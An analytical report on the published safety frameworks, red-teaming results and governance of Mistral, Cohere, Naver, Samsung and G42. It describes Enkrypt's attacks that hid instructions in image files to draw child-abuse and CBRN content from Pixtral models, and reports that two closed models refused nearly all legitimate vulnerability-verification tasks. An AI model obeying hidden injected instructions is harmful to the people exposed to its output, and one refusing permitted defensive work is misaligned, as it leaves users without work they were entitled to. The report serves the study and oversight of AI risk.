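Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the date as 27 October. The weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

In the weeks between, Mistral had security companies, "vetted partners" and state authorities red-team the model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This was sensible because it let testers see more of what the model can do without its safeguards. The main weakness of Amazon's cyber tests of Nova Premier was that they showed less of this. But the state authorities' findings don't appear to be public, and Mistral identified its early testers only as governments and enterprises, according to *Mistral releases open weights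 for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether anyone had the power to stop the release.

Mistral reports that Large 4 solved 93% of the Cybench hacking challenges, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite solved at most 15%. The companies may have run the challenges differently, for example by allowing more attempts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Despite the low score, Amazon published a verdict on whether its model had crossed a danger threshold. Mistral presented its score as a selling point and has no public threshold to compare it with.

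Outside tests also found strong cyber skills. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reported that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, scored the preview at 82% on a test of reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities. The preview did much worse on the firm's two other cyber tests, scoring 51% and 16%, and at least five Chinese open models beat it on general ability. The consultancy Booz Allen tested Large 4 on its own benchmark for finding flaws in source code and praised the results. These tests measure how useful the model is and don't show how much it would help an attacker. No published CBRN test of Large 4 is known.

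The main safety figure Mistral published with the weights is the model's 96.6% refusal rate on malicious cyber requests from three public benchmarks. The other open models in its comparison refused between 51% and 94%. This is a good result on Mistral's own test, but it describes the model as released, before any user has trained the refusals away. Mistral had given its testers a less restricted version of the same model, so it knew the restrictions could be loosened.

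### Outside tests of older models

The most alarming outside results come from Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and so benefits when customers worry about unsafe models. Its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, two models that can read images as well as text. Enkrypt tried to make them produce child sexual exploitation material and information about CBRN weapons.

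Euronews (2025) reported that Pixtral Large was 60 times more prone to producing child sexual exploitation material than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that the Mistral models gave out dangerous CBRN information 18 to 40 times as often. The attacks hid instructions in image files instead of using openly malicious text, according to Newswav's repost of the story, *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*.

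These ratios depend on how rarely the competitors fail. If a competitor fails once in a thousand attempts, a model that fails 60 times as often still fails only 6% of the time. Enkrypt's CBRN ratios also don't measure uplift. Even so, the gap is large, and Enkrypt's commercial interest doesn't account for it, since Enkrypt tested the American models as well.

The child safety finding bears on a separate promise in Mistral's *Child abuse prevention*, to build child protection into how the company develops, deploys and maintains its models. Stanford's report quotes a more specific pledge to stress-test models for child abuse material throughout development. Mistral had made its commitments with Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children. Thorn told Euronews that it wasn't working with Mistral on red teaming at the time, though the two were in discussions. Mistral may have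 tested its models alone, but Enkrypt's results suggest that any such tests missed a great deal or that the fixes didn't work.

The industry group MLCommons rated other Mistral models more favourably. *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* gives the model "Very Good", the second-highest of five grades, on an English chat benchmark whose hazards include child exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* gives the same grade on the French benchmark to a later model with a filter on its answers. These grades do little to contradict Enkrypt's findings, because a chatbot can handle typed requests well and still follow harmful instructions hidden in a picture. The French grade also applies to the model and filter together, and someone running downloaded weights can leave the filter out.

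All of these tests cover models from 2024 or early 2025. Independent researchers could test Large 3 and Large 4 for the same dangers without Mistral's permission, which is an advantage of open weights. No comparable public results are known, so the record is incomplete partly because outsiders haven't tested these models.

### Who should be responsible for safety

Mistral first appeared in the Future of Life Institute's safety index in July 2026 and came last of nine companies. It told the news agency AFP that the method was designed for closed models and penalised open-weight ones. Mistral argued that businesses using an open-weight model decide how to calibrate and deploy it, and can build the safety controls their situation needs. It also said it complied with the AI Act, according to AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*.

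Mistral has given those businesses at least one tool for the job. Its *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules the user writes in plain language, so a bank and a hospital could each set their own limits without retraining the model.

Mistral goes further in cybersecurity and argues that a developer's restrictions can cause harm. Defenders often need to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and several leading closed models refuse that work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1% on the test where Large 4 scored 82%, because they declined the tasks. A security team that runs its own copy of a model also avoids losing access to it during an attack.

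These arguments work for customers who want to be careful, but they are much weaker for deliberate misuse, where the attacker deploys the model and has no reason to install Shieldstral. They also don't show that Mistral can't publish a framework, because a developer can measure what a model does without safeguards, and decide how much danger would be too much, before it releases any weights.

In May 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a French commission of inquiry that Mistral's own models could find the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. Anthropic had given only a handful of organisations access to Mythos so that they could fix flaws first. Mensch was arguing against French dependence on an American supplier and may have exaggerated, but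 if he was right, Mistral had more reason to publish its risk tests.

Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told AFP he had expected more from Mistral given Europe's leading role in AI safety rules. He said the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that, unlike most of the other companies, it never answered the questionnaire. Mistral's complaint about open weights does not explain its rank, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) also publish many open-weight models and all three ranked higher.

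## Cohere's framework and the risks it leaves out

Unlike Mistral, Cohere published a framework. Cohere (2025) announced it on 11 February, the second day of the Paris summit, and linked it to the company's Seoul commitments. Cohere wrote there that it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on practical problems that businesses and governments already face with AI. That choice explains most of what the framework includes and omits.

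### Risk by business use

Cohere sells language models to organisations, which use them for jobs such as summarising contracts and answering customers' questions. In its framework, Cohere (2025) divides the risks from its models into those from malicious use, such as generating material for cybercrime or child sexual exploitation, and those from ordinary use, when an inaccurate or biased answer harms someone. It separately considers threats to its own systems, such as theft of a model or tampering with its training data.

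It then judges how likely and how serious a harm would be in a particular business setting, and gives four examples:

| Harm | Use | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
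| Malware | Asking for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates malicious use as unlikely because employers usually control what staff do with company tools. It accepts that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. The argument about employer control is reasonable for a bank employee using an office assistant, but it does not apply to someone who steals or downloads the model. Cohere gives no data for either of the low ratings.

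### Tests, controls and the release decision

The framework is most specific about security. Cohere limits access to its systems, with tighter rules for unreleased weights, and pays outsiders who find security flaws. Before a significant release, an independent firm tries to break into the model and the software package customers receive it in. Wang and colleagues' study closed too early to count these measures, which would probably have earned Cohere points for weight security and the reporting of flaws.

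Customers can choose between "Safety Modes". The contextual mode allows, for example, an account of a violent historical event, while the strict mode is meant to block violence, profanity and explicit content. Cohere monitors for abuse where it can see how people use a model, and it can cut off the accounts of those who misuse it. Customers who run a model on their own servers have to do this monitoring themselves.

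Cohere also promises red teaming during development and after launch, and says this "may include" outsiders such as the US standards agency NIST. In one exercise, testers reworded the model's safety instructions to see whether it would still follow them, and Cohere turned the results into a test for later versions. The company also promises to run benchmarks such as BOLD, which measures bias in generated text, and to publish the results.

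Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on release to the chief scientist. The framework doesn't mention a risk committee or a review by the board. Cohere considers a model ready for release when tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions, a standard it calls its "bright line".

That rule could stop a release if, for instance, a new model produced more hateful text than the last one. But it couldn't stop a model for being too dangerous, because a model that had become much better at hacking, for example, would not have regressed. Cohere might even count the change as better performance. The rule also works only if the previous model was safe enough. Cohere doesn't define "significant" either.

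### The reason for excluding severe risks

Cohere describes how other developers set thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication, and also mentions biological risks and autonomous research. It doesn't follow their approach because it considers studies of these dangers "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". On biology, it argues that researchers look at access to information but ignore the other steps towards a weapon, and that they don't systematically compare language models with the internet. The framework doesn't mention chemical weapons.

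Cohere's criticism of the research had some merit. Amazon's outside review of Nova Premier, later in 2025, still had no comparison group working without the model.

However, weak studies leave the size of a risk uncertain and don't show that it is small. Microsoft also thought the science was young, but it still set qualitative thresholds. Cohere could have set a provisional threshold too, or tested its own models in the way it thought other researchers should have. Cohere wrote that "more work is needed" on these methods but didn't commit to doing any.

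Cohere's decision to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" is also somewhat circular. A dangerous ability usually becomes observable because somebody tests for it. If Cohere waits for other developers to run those tests, it will learn about the abilities of their models and not its own.

The argument has weakened since Amazon's reviewers found that Nova 2 Lite gave uplift on radiological weapons, one of the areas Cohere had set aside. Amazon published few details of the study, but the study is closer to the kind of evidence Cohere had found lacking.

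### Cohere's defence under the Seoul text

Cohere's framework has neither the thresholds for severe risks nor the promise to halt that the Seoul text calls for. Cohere could defend these omissions by arguing that its customers are businesses, that it controls deployment, and that its models are behind the frontier.

The Seoul text has no exception for companies that sell to businesses. The first defence works better for the White House commitments, because the September version that Cohere signed takes a model's use case into account.

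Controlled deployment is a weaker defence than it sounds. Cohere (2026) explains in its documentation for Command A+, its flagship model of 2026, that most customers run its models in their own environments, where Cohere has no access to what they type. This protects the customers' data, but it also means that the customer has the control and Cohere can't see misuse.

Cohere could best defend these omissions by arguing that its models trail the leaders and so fall outside the Seoul text's definition of a frontier model. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports a score of 37 on Artificial Analysis's general index and claims a lead only over other open models. But Cohere doesn't make this argument in its framework, which has "Frontier Model" in its title. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI* has since quoted its chief executive, Aidan Gomez,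 on meeting demand for "frontier AI that's powerful enough to compete".

Cohere also presented the framework as part of its Seoul commitments, which suggests it thought those commitments applied. If they did, it kept the promise to publish a document but not the promise to set thresholds. Like Mistral, which published no framework, Cohere has not publicly named a level of danger at which it would hold back a model. A company can therefore meet the duty to publish while committing to very little, so checking only whether a framework exists is not enough.

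### Where Cohere lost points

Cohere's framework scored 8% in the SaferAI study, the lowest of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues did give it 75% for concentrating on severe and probable risks, the highest score on that criterion, because the framework weighs likelihood against severity. Its total is low mainly because it leaves so much out. It scored 0% on 38 of the 65 criteria, including all five on how a company tests for dangerous capabilities. These cover how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities, how often they test, whether they allow for later improvements to the model, and whether outsiders vet or repeat the work.

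A little more text would have helped Cohere on two of the criteria. The first is a policy to pause development or deployment when a company can't show that its safeguards are strong enough. Cohere was the only company to get 0%, and none got more than 50%. Microsoft got 25% for its promise to pause, though the researchers found the trigger vague. Cohere might have matched Microsoft by promising not to release any model that gives a non-expert meaningful help with a biological weapon until tests show that its safeguards prevent this. A measurable trigger and a procedure for withdrawing a released model would have helped it score higher.

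The second criterion covers how well a company justifies leaving risks out. A good justification draws on scientific literature, a transparent analysis of threats, or named outside experts who agreed with the decision. Companies get further credit for explaining what would make them add a risk later. Cohere got 10%, partly because it criticised a body of research without identifying the studies. The page where it makes this criticism links to a single paper. G42 got 25% after naming its advisers, who included SaferAI, and listing autonomy and manipulation as risks it might add.

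Cohere could have promised to reconsider biological risks once a controlled study found that a comparable model helped people more than the internet did. Cohere faulted other researchers for not making that comparison, so the promise would have followed from its own argument.

If Cohere had scored 50% on both criteria, its overall score would have risen to between 11% and 12%, about level with Magic's. The pause policy accounts for only about 3% of the total, although the promise to halt is the strongest in the Seoul text. Adding a pause policy would therefore have changed Cohere's obligations much more than its score.

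The study makes two small errors about Cohere. It says Cohere rejected CBRN risks as a group, which overstates what Cohere wrote, since the company never mentioned chemical weapons. It also attributes to Cohere a sentence about studying models in use that isn't in the company's framework. The misattribution probably didn't affect Cohere's 25% score on the relevant criterion, because the researchers' reasoning relies on other passages.

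### Command A+ and its safety documents

Cohere released Command A+ on 20 May 2026 and called it its most powerful language model. In the launch post, Cohere compares the model with its 2025 predecessor, Command A Reasoning. The score on a test of customer service using tools rose from 37% to 85%, and the score on difficult command-line tasks from 3% to 25%. The post does not compare the safety of the two models, although Cohere's bright line depends on such a comparison.

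The model card from Cohere Labs (2026), the company's research arm, covers the model's design, languages and use of tools, but has no safety results or section on limitations. According to Cohere's documentation, the model supports Safety Modes and the company filtered toxic or harmful content from the training data. None of these three documents includes a test for CBRN uplift or self-replication, or enough information to tell whether the model met Cohere's release rule.

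This doesn't prove a breach, because Cohere promised in its framework to publish evaluation results and model limitations but didn't say they would be in each model card. It directs readers to a separate page on responsible use and may publish some results there. But a customer who finds the model through its card will see little safety information.

### Open weights and European law

Anyone can download Command A+ under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, a first for Cohere according to VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations*. Cohere had released the weights of earlier Command models for non-commercial use. Its contracts with customers still include a usage policy, but the Apache licence doesn't restrict what people use the model for.

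The most compressed version of Command A+ runs on one or two data-centre chips, and people downloaded it about 86,000 times in a month. Cohere assumed that an employer was controlling the user when it gave malware a low rating. A criminal who downloads the model has no such employer and no account for Cohere to cut off. The framework's risk table has no example for this situation, and Cohere would need one to apply its own method to the model.

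Command A+ probably doesn't reach the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It uses 25 billion parameters per token, so by the formula applied to Microsoft's model, it would have needed about 67 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, twice as many as Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1. It is less clear whether Command A Reasoning falls short, even though it is older and weaker, because it uses all 111 billion of its parameters for every token and would have needed only about 15 trillion training tokens.

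Cohere, like Mistral, signed the whole Code of Practice and would have to give the AI Office a framework if one of its models passed the threshold. Stelling and colleagues note that drafts of the Code emphasised CBRN and loss-of-control risks, so that framework would probably have to be very different from the one Cohere published in 2025.

### Security checks, updates and the merger

Since 2025, Cohere has done more on security than on severe risks. In October 2025, it committed to model signing, which lets customers check that nobody has tampered with a model's files. In May 2026, it obtained authorisation under FedRAMP High, a demanding US government security standard for cloud services, through the company Second Front Systems. Both steps fit the framework's priorities, and the authorisation involves outside scrutiny, but neither shows whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

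Cohere promised to update the framework as it developed new practices but gave no schedule. In December 2026, its announcement still described the document as the first published version. Companies often leave old announcements unedited, so this is only weak evidence that Cohere has not updated the framework.

In April 2026, Cohere agreed to acquire the German developer Aleph Alpha in a deal that valued the combined business at about $20 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. ITPro reported that the deal still needed final regulatory approval in September. The merged company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, so it would be hard to argue that Cohere's earlier promises had lapsed.

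Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach is due to become Cohere's chief research officer when the deal closes. Under the framework, the chief scientist has the final say on releases, and the companies' announced plans don't specify whether that will change.

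## Naver and Samsung in South Korea

Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X language models, made self-directed AI one of the two dangers its framework covers. Cohere left that danger out of its own framework because it thought the research was too weak. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"* reports that Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, promised the framework at the Seoul summit. Naver published it on 17 June 2024, almost eight months before the deadline, but replaced much of its content in 2026.

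### The two risks in Naver's 2024 framework

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) divides severe risks into loss of control and misuse. Naver defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Misuse means people deliberately using a system to cause harm, and Naver's main example is biochemical weapons.

Naver handles the two risks with separate tools. For loss of control, it uses a "risk assessment scale" to examine whether the risk grows as AI systems advance. It sorts systems into three classes and sets a testing interval for only one of them:

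| Class | Naver's description | How often Naver assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale AI | Hyperscale AI systems | No cycle |
| Frontier AI | The highest capabilities that exist now or will arrive in the next few years | Every three months, or when performance increases sixfold |
| Future AI | Systems that do not exist yet | To be decided later |

The three-month interval is a weaker commitment than it appears in the table, because the accompanying text describes quarterly evaluation as "our goal". Naver's press release omitted the word "goal" and presented the assessments as something the company does. If Naver missed a quarter, it would break the promise in the press release but only fall short of the goal in the framework.

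It is also unclear what has to increase sixfold. It can't be an ordinary test score, since a model that already gets 20% of the answers right has no room for that much improvement. Naver suggests training compute can serve as an indicator, which makes more sense. But compute that grew sixfold every three months would grow about 1,300-fold in a year, so only a sudden jump, such as a new model much larger than the last, would meet the trigger.

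A bigger problem is that HyperCLOVA X may not be in the class that Naver has to test. Elsewhere in the framework, Naver describes itself as the third in the world to build its own "hyperscale" language model, and hyperscale is the class with no testing cycle. Naver may have used the word loosely, and it also wrote that large language models should have periodic reviews, whatever their class. Still, a company could use the framework to justify skipping the quarterly assessments.

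### How the release matrix works

For misuse, Naver uses a matrix that combines the purpose of a system with its need for safety guardrails:

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until additional safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

If a public chatbot proved good at designing toxic agents, Naver would have to restrict that ability and hold back the release until the safeguards worked. It could give authorised users access to a specialised system with the same ability if the need for guardrails was low, but could not deploy the system if the need was high. Naver says this last case may arise "in theory".

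The matrix gives clear instructions once somebody places a system in it, but Naver doesn't explain how to tell a low need from a high one. The company asks teams to calculate the probability of each risk without saying what probability is too high. This is probably why METR credited Naver with a condition for halting deployment but not with a capability threshold.

The matrix's stopping rule also applies only to misuse, and the framework sets no fixed schedule for checking that risk. Naver promised to check the risk of losing control every three months, but nothing in the framework would oblige it to stop if the other tool showed that this risk was rising.

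Naver's decision process is stronger than Microsoft's, where executives decide, or Cohere's, where the chief scientist does. Naver's Future AI Center discusses possible risks, a working group chooses which ones to raise, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. The center also had some standing. Naver set it up in January 2024 directly under the chief executive, with a team of about 100, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*.

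### Little sign of the quarterly assessments

If Naver had met its goal of quarterly assessments, it would have completed eight by July 2026, when it published a new framework. No published results from any of them are known, nor are any tests of the 2025 and 2026 HyperCLOVA X models for loss of control or biochemical weapons.

Naver's published safety work is older and mostly about other problems. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*, the April 2024 technical report on HyperCLOVA X gave the model a score of 67.32 for truthfulness and lack of bias, six or seven points above Meta's Llama 2. Naver has run a red team since 2021. In April 2024, it held a public red-teaming contest in seven areas, which included bias, disinformation, illegal content and cyberattacks but not weapons or loss of control.

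Naver also built Korean datasets for testing how models handle bias and sensitive questions. These are useful because a test written for American users can miss a slur or stereotype that any Korean reader would notice. But all of this work predates the framework or addresses different risks, so it can't show that Naver carried out the framework.

Naver may have done the assessments and kept them private, or it may never have done them. It could also have decided that its models weren't frontier AI and didn't need assessments. Under the Seoul text, companies should be open about how they implement their promises, and Naver could have said in one sentence which of these was true.

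### The 2026 version

Naver published *AI Safety Framework 2.0* on 7 July 2026. Naver now calls the 2024 document "Beta", a word that doesn't appear in it.

| Subject | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Loss of control and misuse | Harm to life and physical safety, economic harm, and unjust discrimination |
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, mainly language models | Services, which may combine several models |
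| Schedule | Every three months for frontier AI, or after a sixfold increase | Before launch for the riskiest services, with further evaluations afterwards |
| Strictest response | Do not deploy | An impact assessment before launch and continued evaluation |
| Example of a severe risk | Biochemical weapons | None |
| Final decision | The board or its risk committee | The same |

Naver made the change because it now builds AI into search, shopping and other services, often mixing its own models with other companies'. The same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another, which is a good reason to check services. Microsoft's small cyber model is an example of a danger that testing one model can miss.

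Naver doesn't justify dropping the old checks or explain why loss of control has disappeared. The timing is odd, because in the same document it describes a move towards agents that "autonomously reason and act" for users. A weapons risk might fit under harm to life, but Naver never mentions one. Services in the highest-risk group need more assessment, but Naver names no result that would stop a launch. The closest it comes to a stopping rule is a promise to determine whether each service meets its safety standards, but it hasn't published those standards or said what happens when a service fails.

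The Seoul text allows revisions, so a new version is not a breach in itself. But in 2024 Naver only partly met the promises on thresholds and halting, and it is further from meeting them now. Naver's safety page presents only the new version, though Naver could answer that it never formally withdrew the older one. The copy of the older text on its website names the AI Safety Center as the manager. Naver founded that center only in March 2026, so somebody has updated at least the cover since then.

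The outside scores for Naver, including SaferAI's 10%, are based on the 2024 version. Naver scored unusually well on testing frequency, but the new version has no testing schedule.

There is slightly more evidence that Naver uses the new process. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework* that Naver applied its internal ethics and safety review to AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June, at every stage from design to launch. This is Naver's own account, and it includes no results from the review. Naver has also promised regular publications such as a "NAVER AI Safety Progress Report", which could give outsiders something to check.

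### Samsung's on-device framework

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* describes in five pages how the company manages data and tests models for consumer electronics. METR linked to it in March 2025, so Samsung published it no later than a few weeks after the Paris deadline.

Samsung tests each model in four phases. Its evaluators first agree with the developers on the likely threats and the scope of the tests. They then choose public benchmarks, design attacks, and pick other models for comparison. In the third phase, they run the benchmarks and attack the model by hand and with automated tools, in an environment separate from the live product. Finally, the developers fix the problems, for example by retraining the model or switching to a safer one, and the evaluators plan another assessment.

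This is a sensible process for a phone assistant. The benchmarks measure toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, which are the failures a phone's owner is most likely to meet. The Seoul commitments are about severe risks, however, and the document fits them poorly:

| Seoul paragraph | What Samsung's framework contains | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | A safety assessment for each model and periodic evaluation, but no test for severe risks | Partial |
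| 2. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Nothing | None |
| 3. Explain the safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds | Retraining or choosing a safer model, with no threshold to stay below | Partial |
| 4. Explain what happens at a threshold, and don't develop or deploy if safeguards fall short | Nothing | None |
| 5. Keep improving how the company assesses and reduces risk | Reassessment after fixes, and updates when laws change | Partial |
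| 6. Assign responsibility and resources | An AI Strategy Team that manages the process with other departments | Mostly |
| 7. Be open about implementation | A public description of the process, but no results or promise to publish any | Partial |
| 8. Explain how outsiders take part, if at all | Nothing | None |

Comparing a Samsung model with its rivals can show that it is more toxic, but Samsung sets no threshold for how much worse would be too much. The closest Samsung comes to a promise to halt is the option of switching to a safer model, which would in effect keep the worse one off the market. Samsung only offers this as something for the development team to consider.

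Samsung's *AI Ethics*, a web page updated in June 2026, describes some of the company's AI governance. An AI Governance Council reports important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. Samsung's safety checks cover "dangerous information" as well as bias and leaks of personal data, but the page doesn't explain whether that includes information about weapons. The Korea Standards Association has provided outside scrutiny by certifying the AI management system of Samsung's home appliance business, but this scrutiny applies more to appliances than to language models.

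### Which promise Samsung thinks it kept

On the same page, Samsung claims to have fulfilled its commitments under the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", including by announcing its safety framework. It doesn't mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it also signed.

The Business Pledge is separate from the Seoul commitments. Companies made the pledge on 22 May 2024, the day after the commitments, and Naver and Samsung both signed it. It includes cooperation with AI safety institutes and ways to identify AI-generated content, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development"*. The two could easily be confused, since The Korea Times (2024) reported that the pledge aligned with the previous day's commitments.

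Samsung may have used the name Korean readers knew better. The Paris deadline for a framework came from the Seoul commitments, which suggests Samsung had both in mind. But nothing on the page would lead readers to look for thresholds or a promise to halt, and Samsung's claim to have kept its word is much more plausible to readers who don't look for them.

### Samsung's own models and Google's

Samsung trains its own generative AI on public, licensed and synthetic data and uses it for functions that run on its devices, according to its summary of its training data. It could make a good case that models this small aren't frontier models and that the Seoul commitments therefore don't cover them, but it hasn't made that argument in its framework or on its ethics page.

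The defence doesn't cover everything Samsung has built. In November 2024, Samsung announced the second generation of Gauss, its main family of models, in three sizes. It designed the smallest for devices with limited computing power and the largest for the best performance. The larger models may also have been well behind the frontier, but a framework for on-device AI doesn't clearly apply to them.

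Many of the AI features on Samsung's Galaxy phones also depend on Google's Gemini models. These are the most capable models Samsung offers the public, and Google's framework covers their development. Samsung hasn't explained what it would do if it disagreed with Google's assessment of a model, just as Microsoft hasn't for OpenAI's models. Samsung's published summary of training data leaves out third-party systems, and its safety framework doesn't mention them.

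### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. These requirements resemble the Seoul commitments, except that the reports go to the government and developers need not publish them.

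When the law took effect, the threshold for these duties was 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. By the formula applied to Microsoft's model, a system that used 100 billion parameters per token would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, five times as many as Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1. No Korean model is known to have come close. The part of the law that most resembles the Seoul promises therefore probably places no duty on Naver or Samsung for the models they build themselves.

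Another part of the law, which affects Naver more directly, sets rules for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, whatever the size of the model. Naver uses this category in its 2026 framework to decide which services belong to the "special domain". The law may have encouraged Naver to shift its focus from dangerous models to sensitive services, and Naver lists it among its reasons for revising the framework.

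The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. The absence of fines in 2026 is therefore not evidence that a company complied.

### The safety institute and the national model contest

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024. In the 2026 framework, Naver names the institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association as partners, but doesn't say whether the institute has tested HyperCLOVA X. Samsung doesn't mention the institute in its framework or on its ethics page, even though it claims to have fulfilled a pledge that included cooperation with such bodies. Neither company's safety documents contain a result from the institute.

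In August 2025, the science ministry chose Naver's cloud division as one of five competitors in a government contest to build a national foundation model. It dropped Naver after the first round in January 2026. The deciding issue was originality, because the part of Naver's model that processed images used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The decision therefore provides no outside evidence about whether the model was dangerous or whether Naver had followed its own framework.

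## G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, promised more outside checking than Naver or Samsung, including a yearly external audit. It published its Frontier AI Safety Framework days before the Paris summit, after taking advice from METR and SaferAI. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body in Abu Dhabi, also signed the Seoul commitments but has no known safety framework.

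### Thresholds and levels of protection

G42's initial list of dangers has two entries, biological threats and cybersecurity threats. In the passage METR quotes, G42 says it will monitor for models that "could facilitate biological security threats", and it uses nearly the same words for cybersecurity. Read literally, this wording would cover far more models than Amazon's threshold, which a model meets only if it can guide a non-expert all the way to a working weapon. But almost any capable model could "facilitate" a threat a little, so much depends on how G42's evaluators interpret that word.

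The list covers two dangers and leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also leaves out autonomy, although G42 announced in its press release that the framework had clear thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks". G42 describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation on its website only as "potential future additions".

As a model becomes more dangerous, it needs stronger safeguards against misuse and stronger security against theft. G42 has four levels of each:

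| Level | Safeguards against misuse | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No significant security risk, so G42 could release the weights openly |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls, red teaming, simulated attacks |
| 3 | Red teaming, adversarial testing, release in phases | Encryption, access that needs more than one person, a network that trusts no user by default |
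| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

Stelling and colleagues gave the framework's security goals 90%, the highest score of the twelve companies, partly because G42 aims to make theft highly unlikely even by state-sponsored groups. They gave the safeguards against misuse 50%. G42 defines these in detail for the first three levels but not the fourth, so it would still have to work them out if a model reached that level.

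### The provisions that put G42 ahead on governance

SaferAI scored G42 well above Microsoft and Amazon on governance. Because it had helped draft G42's framework, the individual provisions are more informative than the total:

| Provision | G42 | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A management committee for AI risk | 90% | 0% | 0% or 10% |
| Someone placed to challenge management | 50% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
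| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| An executive risk officer | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Oversight by the board of directors | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |

The study gives inconsistent figures for Amazon's committee score, but both are far below G42's. G42's promise of annual external audits also helped its score. Microsoft acknowledged the value of outside review but didn't commit to an audit, and got only 10%. On incident response, G42 got 50% and Microsoft no more than 10%.

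Most of G42's committee score comes from its Frontier AI Governance Board. The name is a little misleading, because the members were four G42 employees: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The general counsel may well object to a risky release, but works for the same chief executive as the people who want it. G42 therefore scores low for oversight by directors despite having this board.

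G42 also promised its board and senior executives an internal report on capability tests at least every six months. Outsiders cannot check this because the reports are private.

### What G42 published afterwards

G42 published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) on 7 October 2025, eight months after the framework. G42 had said the report would share "key safety insights and risk assessments". The report explains how G42 assesses a system before development and again before deployment, and what G42 asks of outside suppliers, but it doesn't include assessment results for any named model.

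The report does say that 92% of full-time employees had completed basic AI training and that a G42 programme had added 14 billion Arabic tokens to the Jais language model. It doesn't say whether anyone tested Jais's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. G42 kept its promise to publish a report, but on a fair reading of its own announcement, the report left out the most important part.

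The governance board had apparently changed too. The report describes a Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee but doesn't name its members. The committee reviews frontier models and can stop a project if the team can't reduce the risk enough. Above it is an executive council that G42 called "ready to actively engage". That suggests the council had not yet started work, although G42 had planned to set up its governance structures within the first six months.

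Andrew Jackson, who led the original board as chief responsible AI officer, had become group chief AI officer by February 2026, according to G42 (2026). G42 hasn't said whether he still leads the reviews. If he does, the same person may be responsible for both promoting G42's AI and deciding when it is too dangerous.

The promises about outside review and reporting have the weakest record:

| Promise | Public record |
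|---|---|
| Annual external audit | Still described as a future step in October 2025; no completed audit known |
| Annual transparency report | One in October 2025; no 2026 edition known |
| Internal test reports every six months | No confirmation |

In October 2025, the framework was only eight months old and its first audit was not yet overdue, but the audit should have taken place by February 2026. G42 never promised to publish the findings, so an auditor may have reported privately. Even so, G42 could easily have named the auditor and given the date. Its February 2026 list of achievements in responsible AI included the framework, the transparency report and a "Responsible AI Compendium", but no audit.

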